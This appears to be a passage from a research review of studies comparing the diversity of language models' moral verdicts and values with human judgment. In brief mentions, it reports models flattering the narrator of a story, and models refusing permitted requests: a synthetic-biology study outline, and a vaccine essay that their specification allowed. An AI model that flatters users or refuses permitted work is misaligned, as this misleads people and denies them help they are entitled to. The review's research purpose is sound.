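A model can match the overall distribution of answers and still misrepresent every group. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size answer a question with two options, A and B. The first group chooses A 80% of the time and the second chooses it 20% of the time. When the model represents each group in turn, it chooses A 20% of the time for the first and 80% for the second. Overall, people and model both choose A half the time, so the total variation distance is 0, but within each group it is 0.6.

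In the coffee-fund case, the groups might be managers and junior staff. A chatbot that matched the average office worker could still tell a junior employee that most junior staff would report the colleague, when most would not.

Checking each group separately requires enough people in each. If 25 managers answer and 80% of them would report her, the standard error is 8 percentage points. Dividing the managers further by age and gender would soon leave too few people in each group for a useful comparison.

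### Verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of values in free text. It uses a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

1. Collect. The researchers gathered 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. Each reply gives a verdict and usually a reason.
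2. Rewrite. GPT-4o-mini retold each post as a neutral story without the forum's jargon.
3. Filter. GPT-4o-mini then checked each retelling three times for signs that it came from the forum. Only the 7.2% that it never flagged stayed in the dataset. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma.
4. Ask the models. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, at temperature 1, calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and giving a short rationale.
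5. Compare. For each dilemma, the researchers took the difference between the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. With two options, this equals the total variation distance.

The GPT models were off by about 25 percentage points on average, and the Claude models by slightly more. Models given sampled ages and genders did no better than the plain GPT models. What the paper calls a council, which draws each verdict from a randomly chosen model, had the smallest error, at 22 points.

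The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of consensus, from an even split to full agreement, so the majority verdict has about 75% support on average. A program that always gave the majority verdict would be off by about 25 points on average, and so would one that tossed a fair coin many times per dilemma. The average error alone therefore can't distinguish a model that always gives the majority verdict from one that answers at random.

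The results by level of consensus distinguish the models from a coin flip. A coin flip would do well on the most divided dilemmas and badly on the ones where people nearly agree, but the models did the opposite. They came close to people where consensus was above 90%, while near an even split the GPT models were off by about 34 points and the council by about 30. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) report that models often settled on a single verdict in these divided cases, usually "acceptable".

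### The values behind the verdicts

To compare reasons as well as verdicts, Russo and colleagues ran the value extractor from *Value Kaleidoscope* on every human and model rationale. This produced 3,783 different value expressions, some as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Software grouped them into 73 clusters by their embeddings, and GPT-4o-mini named the clusters and moved misplaced expressions. Five people then independently revised the result, and four reached the same list of 60 values.

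| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Tenth value | responsibility, 3.2% | freedom, 2.1% |
| Top ten together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

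Models and people share nine of their ten most common values, but the models rely on them far more. Based on the table, the effective number of values across all the dilemmas must be between about 12 and 18 for the models and between 39 and 53 for people, depending on how the remaining mentions are divided among the other 50 values.

The gap between people and models is smaller within a single dilemma than when all the dilemmas are pooled. The average normalized entropy within a dilemma was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. If the divisor is ln 60, the effective numbers are about 7 and 10, a ratio of roughly 1.6 to 1 before rounding. The pooled ratio is somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Part of the pooled gap is probably because people bring up different values for different subjects, while models bring up autonomy and care almost everywhere. The small number of rationales per dilemma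 also lowers people's entropy more than the models', so the true gap within a dilemma is probably wider than measured. The measured gap was widest on the dilemmas where people disagreed most about the verdict.

One of the paper's other results is hard to reconcile with the table. Among the values that Russo and colleagues list as most underused by models, inclusivity has the largest difference, at 41% more frequent among people. But outside the top ten, people's share of mentions is 3.5 times the models' share, so the average value there should be about 250% more frequent among people. The figures could both be right if the 41% compares raw counts and the models mention many more values in total. In that case, models would mention the rarer values nearly as often as people do, but these would make up a smaller share of the total because models mention autonomy and care so often.

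### Rewritten posts and overlapping values

People judged the original posts and models judged the retellings. Russo and colleagues had a good reason for this difference. On the original posts, models matched commenters well when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but much less well when more than 90% condemned the narrator. This suggests that the models were flattering whoever told the story. On the retellings, they matched commenters about equally well in both cases.

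The retellings could still have removed details behind some of the reasons people gave. Suppose the coffee-fund post mentions that the colleague brings in cake for everyone's birthday. A commenter might bring up gratitude, but a model reading a shorter version without the cake could not. Russo and colleagues tested the retellings by asking 100 people multiple-choice questions about the plot. Between 86% and 92% of those who read a retelling chose the answer most common among those who read the original. This shows that the retellings kept the main events, but not that people would reach the same verdicts from them or mention the same values. The simplest way to find out would be to have people judge the retellings.

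The instructions differed too. The prompt told each model to act as an impartial moral evaluator and give a concise explanation, whereas commenters could write at any length and from any standpoint.

The list of values also has problems. A silhouette score measures how much closer an item is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one, where 1 means clearly separated and 0 means on the boundary. The 73 clusters scored 0.09, so the software found few natural divisions, and the final list depends mainly on later revisions by GPT-4o-mini and the five annotators. It has separate entries for care, compassion, nurturing, sensitivity, thoughtfulness and consideration. A group of commenters who used all six equally often would have an effective number of 6, but if every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the similarity-sensitive version is only 1.2. People's greater diversity could therefore come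 partly from a more varied vocabulary. The published list also has 59 entries rather than 60, and it omits honesty, one of the most common values.

These problems make the size of the gap in values uncertain. They matter less for the verdicts, which don't depend on the list. The verdicts also varied too little on dilemmas that divided people.

### Prompting with sampled values

Russo and colleagues tried to close the gap by telling the model which values to weigh. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, starts from the share of each value in all the human rationales. It then estimates a separate mix for each topic, such as family or work, using a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares. The setting α controls how closely each topic's mix follows the overall one. For every judgment, the method draws a few values from the topic's mix and gives them weights that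 sum to 1, so one judgment might rest mostly on loyalty and another on privacy. It then instructs the model to judge the dilemma by those weighted values alone.

| Measure | Before | With sampled values | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in verdicts | 22 points | 8 points | |
| Difference on the most divided dilemmas | 31 points | 5 points | |
| Top-ten share of value mentions | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
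| Normalized entropy of values | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The improvement in the last two rows of the second and third columns is less impressive than it looks, because a model that names values from a list it was given is partly following instructions. The improvement in verdicts is more informative, because the profiles don't contain the verdicts. An average difference of 8 points is about what chance would produce between two groups of 32 commenters from the same forum.

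The 5-point figure for the most divided dilemmas is lower than expected from chance, since two such groups would differ by about 10 points there. Averaging over repeated runs might explain this. With enough samples, a model that split its verdicts evenly on all of these dilemmas would also get about 5 points, without having learned anything about why people disagree. But random variation alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve the match. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as fairness and loyalty, also varied from one judgment to the next but did not improve it.

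On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values, the average difference fell from 24 points to 11, and the entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.50, compared with 0.55 for people. The method therefore also works on new dilemmas, but less well.

Most users see only one response, so Russo and colleagues also combined several sampled profiles into a single rationale. One hundred people each compared five of these with ordinary rationales. They rated the combined ones as more pluralistic, at 4.46 out of 7 against 4.11, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The researchers report this preference as statistically significant, but it would not be significant in a simple test on 500 comparisons, because chance could easily produce a split of 258 to 242.

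Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people and models chose the moral principles behind their judgments from a list. Models often chose different principles from people even when their verdicts matched. The overlap between the leading models and people was lowest for principles of duty, at 0.235 on a scale where 1 means identical choices. These models also agreed with one another more than the human annotators did.

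### One model and many people

Comparing thousands of commenters with repeated samples from one model may seem unfair. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) raises this objection after studying how people and a model interpret words like "only" and "even". The model's ratings stayed almost the same at every temperature from 0 to 2. According to the paper, repeated runs of a model vary around one fixed judgment, while people vary because they interpret the words differently. If so, the fair comparison for a model's spread is the spread of one person's answers over time.

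Two studies measured how often people go against their own usual choice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and some of the choices were repeated in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, participants went against their usual choice at most 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time when opinion was divided. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, who went against their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, more often for harder choices.

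We can use these figures to separate variation within people from variation between them. For one of the divided choices in the 2024 study, 63% of responses favoured one patient and 37% the other, which gives an effective number of 1.93. The average participant made their own usual choice 86% of the time, which gives an effective number of at most 1.50 within one person. The diversity between people is therefore at least 1.93/1.50 = 1.29. A model with an effective number of 1.5 on this choice would be as varied as a rather indecisive person, but less varied than the group.

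*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) offers a good reply to this objection. By its own account, the paper tests whether the recommendations of a system that many people consult have the same distribution as human judgments, without treating the model as a population. If 10,000 users ask one chatbot about a coffee fund, it replaces the 10,000 friends and relatives they might have asked instead, who would have disagreed with one another. If the chatbot tells nearly everyone the same thing, people get less varied advice, whether its answers come from one fixed judgment or from many.

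This reply justifies comparing the spread of advice, but not treating a model's random variation as a set of different moral outlooks.

Another response to the objection is to count each model once, as each person is counted. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models named one example from each of 14 categories, such as occupations. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for American undergraduates who did a similar task around 2004. These answers don't express values, but two other studies found that models also vary less than people in their values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the value profiles of ten models on a standard questionnaire mostly correlated with one another at 0.85 to 1, while those of 47 people varied widely. *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that the profiles of different models lie close together at the edge of the range of human profiles. Consulting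 several chatbots therefore restores only part of the variety that several people would give.

Models also differ greatly in how much their own answers vary. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgments, measured this by sampling answers repeatedly at temperature 1. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, and Claude Opus 10%.

### Who gets the kidney

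Dickerson and colleagues gave models the same kind of choice between two kidney patients. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Eight models answered the same 14 questions 60 times each. Of the human responses, 17.3% went against the majority. Among the models, between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of responses differed from the most common choice.

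The models were therefore much more deterministic than a group of people, but perhaps no more so than one person. Nine of the 14 questions varied a single attribute, and the participants in the 2024 study almost never changed their minds on easy choices. Finding out would require asking the same people these 14 questions repeatedly.

A second experiment suggests why some of the models vary so little. It used every pairing of eight patient profiles, which combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People usually favoured the younger patient too, except when that patient drank heavily and had been treated for cancer. A model that follows a strict priority rule gives the same answer whenever the two patients differ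 in the deciding attribute, so its answers vary little.

Some of the differences between models and people were in which option they favoured rather than in how much their answers varied. Using the choices from the 2024 study, Dickerson and colleagues found that models matched people where one patient had a clear advantage. On the divisive choices, the models often favoured the patient most people did not choose. Adding randomness to those answers would bring them closer to the human split only by weakening the model's preference for the less popular patient.

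When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin instead of choosing, people used it regularly but the models rarely did. Alternatives such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information" made little difference, although some models responded to the wording.

Training on human decisions improved the overall rate, but as with the reversed subgroups, a better overall rate can hide errors in individual cases. Four open models learned from 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then predicted other decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct to 77% when it had to choose a patient. When the trained models could also flip a coin, they began to do so, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

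### Topics and perspectives in book reviews

Book reviews allow a wider range of responses than moral dilemmas, which offer few verdicts to choose from. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) used reviews to compare people and models without a fixed list of opinions. For each of 100 books, they took 1,000 reviews from Goodreads and grouped the sentences by their embeddings into topics, such as the pace of the plot. They then counted how many of each review's sentences fell under each topic, and used these counts to sort the reviews into five clusters, called perspectives.

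Five models reviewed the same books with a plain prompt at temperature 0.7, with the same prompt at temperature 1.5, and with a prompt that assigned a different persona to each review. The table shows the share of human topics and perspectives that appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

| Model | Topics: plain | Topics: hotter | Topics: personas | Perspectives: plain | Perspectives: hotter | Perspectives: personas |
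|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 72% | 77% | 98% | 29% | 29% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 76% | 92% | 32% | 36% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 52% | 66% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 74% | 69% | 38% | 45% | 44% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73% | 84% | 76% | 43% | 52% | 40% |

Human reviews that the researchers had set aside covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Gemini with personas mentioned nearly every topic that readers care about, but combined them in so few ways that it covered only a third of the perspectives. Personas did better than a higher temperature for three of the models and worse for the two OLMo models, although Majer and colleagues describe the advantage of personas as consistent. Some of the variety from personas also comes from the researcher who writes or selects them, so these figures don't show what an ordinary user would see.

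The perspectives may partly reflect review length. Because the method counts sentences, a long review and a short one with the same opinions can fall into different clusters. Human reviews range from one line to several pages, and a model that always writes three paragraphs would miss some clusters for that reason alone. Using the proportion of sentences on each topic, as in the paper's formal definition, would reduce this problem.

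The Jensen-Shannon divergence for perspectives was low, between 0.06 and 0.09, even though the models missed about half or more of the clusters. Human reviews are concentrated in a few of the five clusters, so leaving out the rare ones barely affects the divergence, just as leaving out the third answer did in the earlier example.

A model's average rating can be close to the human average even when its ratings vary much less. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini gave books 3.48 stars on average, almost the same as the human average of 3.52. But the standard deviation of its ratings was 0.70, compared with 1.30 for people, so it gave far fewer very high or very low ratings.

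### Coverage in open-ended writing

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* compares human and model texts without sorting them into categories. It places both in the same embedding space and draws a circle of fixed radius around each human text. The radius is the median distance from a human text to its 15th-nearest neighbour. A model covers a human text if at least one of its outputs falls inside that text's circle. The study also reports the share of outputs that fall inside at least one circle, a measure similar to validity.

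The researchers ran the same test on a second human sample of the same size to find out what score is realistic. The three tasks were thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Task | Coverage, temperature 0.3 | Coverage, temperature 1 | Coverage, second human sample | Outputs inside a circle, temperature 1 | Outputs inside a circle, second human sample |
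|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 21% | 50% | 89% | 92% | 90% |
| Unrelated words | 22% | 55% | 89% | 97% | 93% |
| Fan fiction | 40% | 53% | 89% | 96% | 90% |

About one human text in ten fell outside every circle around the first sample, because some people write things that nobody else does. The models' outputs fell inside a circle slightly more often than people's did. Together with the models' lower coverage, this suggests that they stay close to typical answers, not that their outputs are better. The gap between models and people was also widest for the most unusual human texts.

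Combining the outputs of several models raised coverage, but each added model contributed less than the one before. The full pool contained more texts than a single human sample but covered less. This is further evidence that the narrowness of model outputs doesn't come only from comparing one model with many people.

The radius strongly affects the scores. For fan fiction, the models' coverage was 36% of the human benchmark with a small radius and 70% with a large one, and it was below the benchmark at every radius tested. A covered passage and its nearest model output may also tell different stories. When people and language models compared such pairs for fan fiction, they judged the themes clearly similar in 52% of cases and the events clearly similar in 32%.

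The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the fan-fiction comparison. The models wrote complete stories of 200 to 250 words on request, while the human texts were passages of the same length from work that fans had published for one another. The human passages that the models missed contained more sentence fragments and more characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Fans may write that way for readers who already know the stories, and a model might too if its prompt described those readers.

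## Does a high score show diverse values or an ambiguous question?

Some researchers take high entropy as a sign of diverse values, and others as a sign that the question is ambiguous. They are often measuring different things, because the entropy formula applies to any set of proportions.

### Four distributions

If someone reports an entropy of 0.69 nats for the coffee-fund question, the figure could describe any of the following:

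- how a model's repeated answers divide
- how a classifier divides its probability among the labels for one answer
- how several annotators' labels for one answer divide
- how people divide over what the user should do

Any one of these can be high while the other three are low. In the invented cases below, 0.69 means an even split between two options and 0.10 means a 98-to-2 split.

| Case | Model's answers | Classifier's probabilities | Annotators' labels | People's judgments |
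|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague wants help falsifying the accounts, and nearly everyone would refuse. The model picks whichever option comes first, and the researcher shuffles the options. | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The model nearly always writes "tell your manager the truth", and nearly everyone agrees. A poorly trained classifier wavers between honesty and loyalty. | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
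| The model nearly always writes "talk to her first; she deserves to hear it from you", and nearly everyone agrees. Half of the annotators label this honesty and half compassion. | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| People split evenly on whether to report the colleague. The model nearly always recommends it. | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains similar mismatches. It has 345 long dilemmas, each with descriptions of characters who weigh the competing values differently. Models had to say whether a given character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". For a character who gives both sides equal weight, the right answer is "ambiguous". Three annotators who didn't know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly across the dataset (kappa 0.985), so their labels had very little entropy even when the character was torn. GPT-5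 answered correctly for only 24% of these torn characters and Claude 4 Sonnet for 51%, though both were right about 95% of the time when the character leaned one way. One person's indecision is therefore different from disagreement between people, and a model can give firm answers in either case.

Ambiguous questions can also produce uniform answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models can settle on an arbitrary reading of an underspecified question and answer it consistently, which keeps uncertainty scores low. If "small sums" means loose change in every response to the coffee-fund prompt, the entropy may be zero even though the wording allows another reading. The paper also found that questions with several correct answers raised uncertainty scores even when the model's answer was right.

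In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' uncertainty with disagreement among human annotators. The two were more closely related in datasets where models seldom chose a label that no annotator had chosen, but they never matched fully. Neither can be used as a measure of the other unless the two have been compared on the same items.

### MoralChoice

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate ambiguity from inconsistency. Its survey, MoralChoice, has 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as braking for a pedestrian. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, as when a dying mother asks for help to end her life.

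Three annotators checked each low-ambiguity scenario, and in 90% of cases all three agreed about whether one action was clearly preferable. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios, had a language model write more, and reviewed the results themselves. Nobody measured how people would divide on these scenarios. One is about whether to pay a friend to write a university paper, a choice most people would probably not find difficult.

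The researchers put every scenario to 28 models in six forms, made from three question templates and two orders of the options. They sampled each form repeatedly at temperature 1 and calculated two quantities:

- the average entropy within a form, which they took as a sign that the question was ambiguous to the model
- the divergence between forms, which shows how much the wording matters

The two add up to the pooled entropy, as in the split derived earlier. With two options, the maximum is 1 bit.

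Most models chose the common-sense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and divided their answers in the high-ambiguity ones, but six small models were unsure even in the low-ambiguity scenarios. Three of these, from OpenAI, were confident under each form of the question but changed their answers when the order of the options or the template changed. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were fairly consistent across forms but uncertain under all of them. People found these scenarios easy, so the entropy within forms here reflects weak models, not ambiguous questions.

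Several large models had the opposite pattern. On the high-ambiguity scenarios, seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average pooled entropy of about 0.7, which Scherrer and colleagues equate with a split of about 80 to 20. That figure must be in bits, because 0.7 nats would be an even split. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 with each other but at most 0.28 with a group made up mostly of open models. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences gave these models a shared leaning. Since the same scenarios produced high entropy in some models and low entropy in others, the entropy can't depend on the question alone.

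Some details of the method make the two quantities harder to tell apart. A model counted as certain if its average entropy within forms was below 0.7 bits, and as consistent if the divergence was below 0.4 bits. A model could meet both standards while choosing one action 85% of the time under three of the forms and the other action 85% of the time under the remaining three. A model that gave no valid answer under a form counted as evenly split, which makes a failure to answer look like indecision. High-ambiguity scenarios also had 10 samples per form, while the others had 5. An evenly divided model would appear to have 0.92 bits of entropy in the first set and 0.83 in the second, which slightly exaggerates the gap between them.

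### Irrelevant stories before the question

The six forms vary only the wording of the question, but the text before it can matter too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reused the MoralChoice scenarios but put a short story first. The stories, about things such as a picnic or a foul smell, were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant and had no bearing on the dilemma.

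Unpleasant stories made all four models less likely to follow moral rules than the other stories did. The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B. In low-ambiguity scenarios, an unpleasant story lowered the rate at which it chose the rule-following action by over 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, though, an unpleasant one lowered the average rate by at most a little over 10 points in any model. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any story at all. The stories averaged 941 characters, far more than the scenarios. Irrelevant pictures changed the rate by 1 or 2 points at most.

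If a model picks the better action 95% of the time without a story and 65% of the time with one, the entropy of its choices more than triples, from 0.20 to 0.65 nats. A diversity score based on entropy would therefore rise sharply, even though people would still agree about the scenario and the model has not acquired any new values.

Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B considered what someone would be likely to do after a bad experience with a messy roommate, so it seems to have treated the question as a request for a prediction. The original MoralChoice templates include "Which of the following would you do?", which allows that reading, so some of the apparent instability may come from an ambiguous question. Asking what someone *should* do would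 be a simple check. Three of the four models are small, and GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect in several of the tests, so stronger current models may be more stable.

### A classifier's entropy as moral ambiguity

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel et al., 2026) computes entropy from a classifier's probabilities and interprets it as "normative ambiguity", meaning that several ethical theories bear on a case. The paper uses 15 theories from three schools: consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by duties; and virtue ethics, which judges them by character. Its dataset has 450 cases, 30 per theory, some written by a language model. The classifier assigned the intended theory 88.9% of the time.

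The classifier's average entropy was 1.66 at first. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which changes a classifier's probabilities the way temperature changes a language model's. With T = 0.6, the entropy fell to 0.61. If these figures are in nats, the effective number of theories per case fell from 5.3 to 1.8, even though the cases were the same.

Rescaling a classifier's probabilities can be justified. If it is right 89% of the time, its average confidence should also be about 89%. This classifier was underconfident. It gave its top choice a probability above 70% in only about 15% of cases, so its average confidence was at most 75%. Choosing T to match confidence to accuracy would make the entropy a clear measure of uncertainty about which label the dataset contains, but more training data could lower that uncertainty without making any case less ambiguous.

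This entropy can be high when the moral verdict is clear and low when it is disputed. Stealing from a charity tin violates duties, causes harm and shows bad character, so a classifier might divide its probability evenly among all 15 theories. That would give the maximum entropy of 2.71 nats, although nobody disputes that the theft is wrong. Suppose instead that the user has promised the colleague to keep her secret but also has a duty to report theft. A classifier might be almost certain that the relevant theory is W. D. Ross's, which is about weighing conflicting duties. The entropy would then be near zero, even though people could disagree sharply about what to do.

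The classifier's errors suggest that much of the entropy may come from overlap between the theories on the list. It mostly confused theories within the same school, such as Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic virtue ethics, or act and preference utilitarianism. Aijaz and colleagues treat these confusions as evidence of ethical overlap. Some of the theories do overlap, but like honesty and candour, they would overlap even in an easy case. A comparison with how much people disagree about the same 450 cases could support their interpretation, but the study doesn't include one.

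### Clearer instructions

Disagreement among several models has better support as a sign of ambiguity. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns gun control. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled 100 texts per study from the same written instructions. If a share p of the models says yes, their disagreement is

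2p(1 − p)

which runs from 0 to 0.5. In the seven studies where people agreed more, it averaged 0.075 on texts that all three people labelled alike and 0.250 on texts that divided them. If one of the 13 models disagrees with the rest, the result is 0.14, and with two it is 0.26. The models were therefore almost unanimous where people were, and typically had a couple of dissenters where people were split.

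For one study of whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that gain may come from the researchers having thought the new rules through together as they wrote them. The models had not helped write the rules, but agreement with people also rose for several of them, to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them.

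This experiment is a good test for ambiguity because it changes the suspected cause and checks whether disagreement falls. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports a similar result for moral judgments in nine languages. When a vignette made the circumstances explicit, ratings diverged much less for nearly every combination of vignette and language. The clearest exception was a case about underreporting income for tax, mainly because of the Indonesian ratings.

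Models and people who agree under one set of instructions may respond differently when the task changes. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) measured how much the share of tweets labelled offensive varies with the design of the task. The standard deviation across designs was 4.6 percentage points for models and 3.3 for people, and for hate speech it was 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is rough because the two groups' designs were not identical. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by 6 points but raised the models' rate by almost 3. A study that uses a language model to label values should therefore try more than one version of the labelling task before attributing differences in the labels to the texts.

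### Twelve models and a specification

AI companies train models partly on documents that set out how the models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between models to look for conflicts and gaps in these documents.

1. Write queries. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations. Language models wrote a request for each pair that forces a choice between the two values, plus versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. In one query, a user wants to tell the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This gave more than 410,000 queries.
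2. Collect responses. Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.
3. Score the values. For each query, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated step then matched each response to the scale, once for each value.
4. Measure disagreement. The researchers took the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value and kept the larger of the two.

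A query counted as high in disagreement if the standard deviation of the models' scores was at least 1.5. The standard deviation is exactly 1.5 if half of the models score 5 and half score 2. Since a standard deviation can't exceed half the range, at least two models must differ by 3 points or more on any high-disagreement query. Over 70,000 queries showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

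To relate disagreement to unclear instructions, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged whether each OpenAI model's response complied with it. A response failed if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table covers 1,000 queries of each kind.

| Queries | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
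|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers sorted queries by how much five OpenAI models disagreed. All five failed to comply with the specification on 9.7% of high-disagreement queries and 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. The researchers argue that at least one of several very different responses should comply with a clear specification, so when none does, the specification is probably at fault. In some of their examples, the specification requires models both to assume good intentions and to avoid helping with harm, so a model breaks one principle by refusing and the other by answering.

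That explanation is convincing for the examples, but the percentages support it less well. Among random queries where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% (1.1/23.9). Among queries that divided OpenAI's models and had at least one failure, all five failed in 6.2% (5.1/82.1). The difference is small enough that it could be chance. Most of the rise in universal failure therefore came with a rise in failures overall, which could be caused by contradictory principles or by queries that are harder to answer well.

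The judges also disagreed about how to apply the specification. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of responses, while the other two each flagged about 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 rated the curriculum compliant because it contained no false statements, while Claude rated it non-compliant because it left out established science. As the researchers point out, such disagreements are further evidence of unclear wording. They also make the failure rates uncertain. If a flag from any one judge counts as a failure, the rate of universal failure at the high end rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

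Agreement between models doesn't show that the instructions are clear either. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation, because the specification asks models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Measuring only disagreement between models would miss this conflict with the specification.

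### Different values or unclear instructions?

Unclear instructions can explain disagreement only among models that share those instructions. Claude and Grok come from companies with different instructions, so they could disagree even if each is following clear rules. The disagreement among OpenAI's five models is better evidence of unclear instructions, though those models also differ in size and training.

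Other results suggest that models have different priorities. On high-disagreement queries, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok models more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Business effectiveness did not differ clearly by company, but some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. However, Claude 4 Opus produced these labels after being told to find what was distinctive about each model's response, which is likely to emphasise differences.

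Refusals and random variation can also raise the disagreement score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than 10% of the high-disagreement requests, and a refusal usually scores low on whichever value the user wanted. Some refusals had little to do with the model's priorities. For example, the researchers attribute Claude 4 Opus's refusal to outline a course of study in synthetic biology to a separate safety filter. The score also includes random variation because it uses only one response per model. Identical models that each had an even chance of scoring 2 or 5 on a query would often produce a standard deviation close to 1.5.

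Different values and unclear instructions can also combine to produce a high score. When a specification doesn't settle a question, a model's answer depends more on whatever else it learned in training. Rewriting an unclear principle, retraining the models and repeating the queries would show how much disagreement the wording had caused, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

### Testing whether value rankings predict behaviour

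If the scores reflect stable priorities, they should predict answers to new queries. A researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as Tim tested this with the same data. He treated each of 43,960 queries as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a method related to chess ratings. Each value gets a strength θ, and the probability that a language model favours value A over value B is

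P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

with an extra term for queries that lean towards one side. For Grok 4, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, which gives a probability of over 99.9% that dramatic craft wins. For GPT-4.1 mini the strengths are 1.71 and −0.02, and the probability is 85%.

The rankings were then used to predict contests left out of the fitting, where guessing would be right half the time.

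| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

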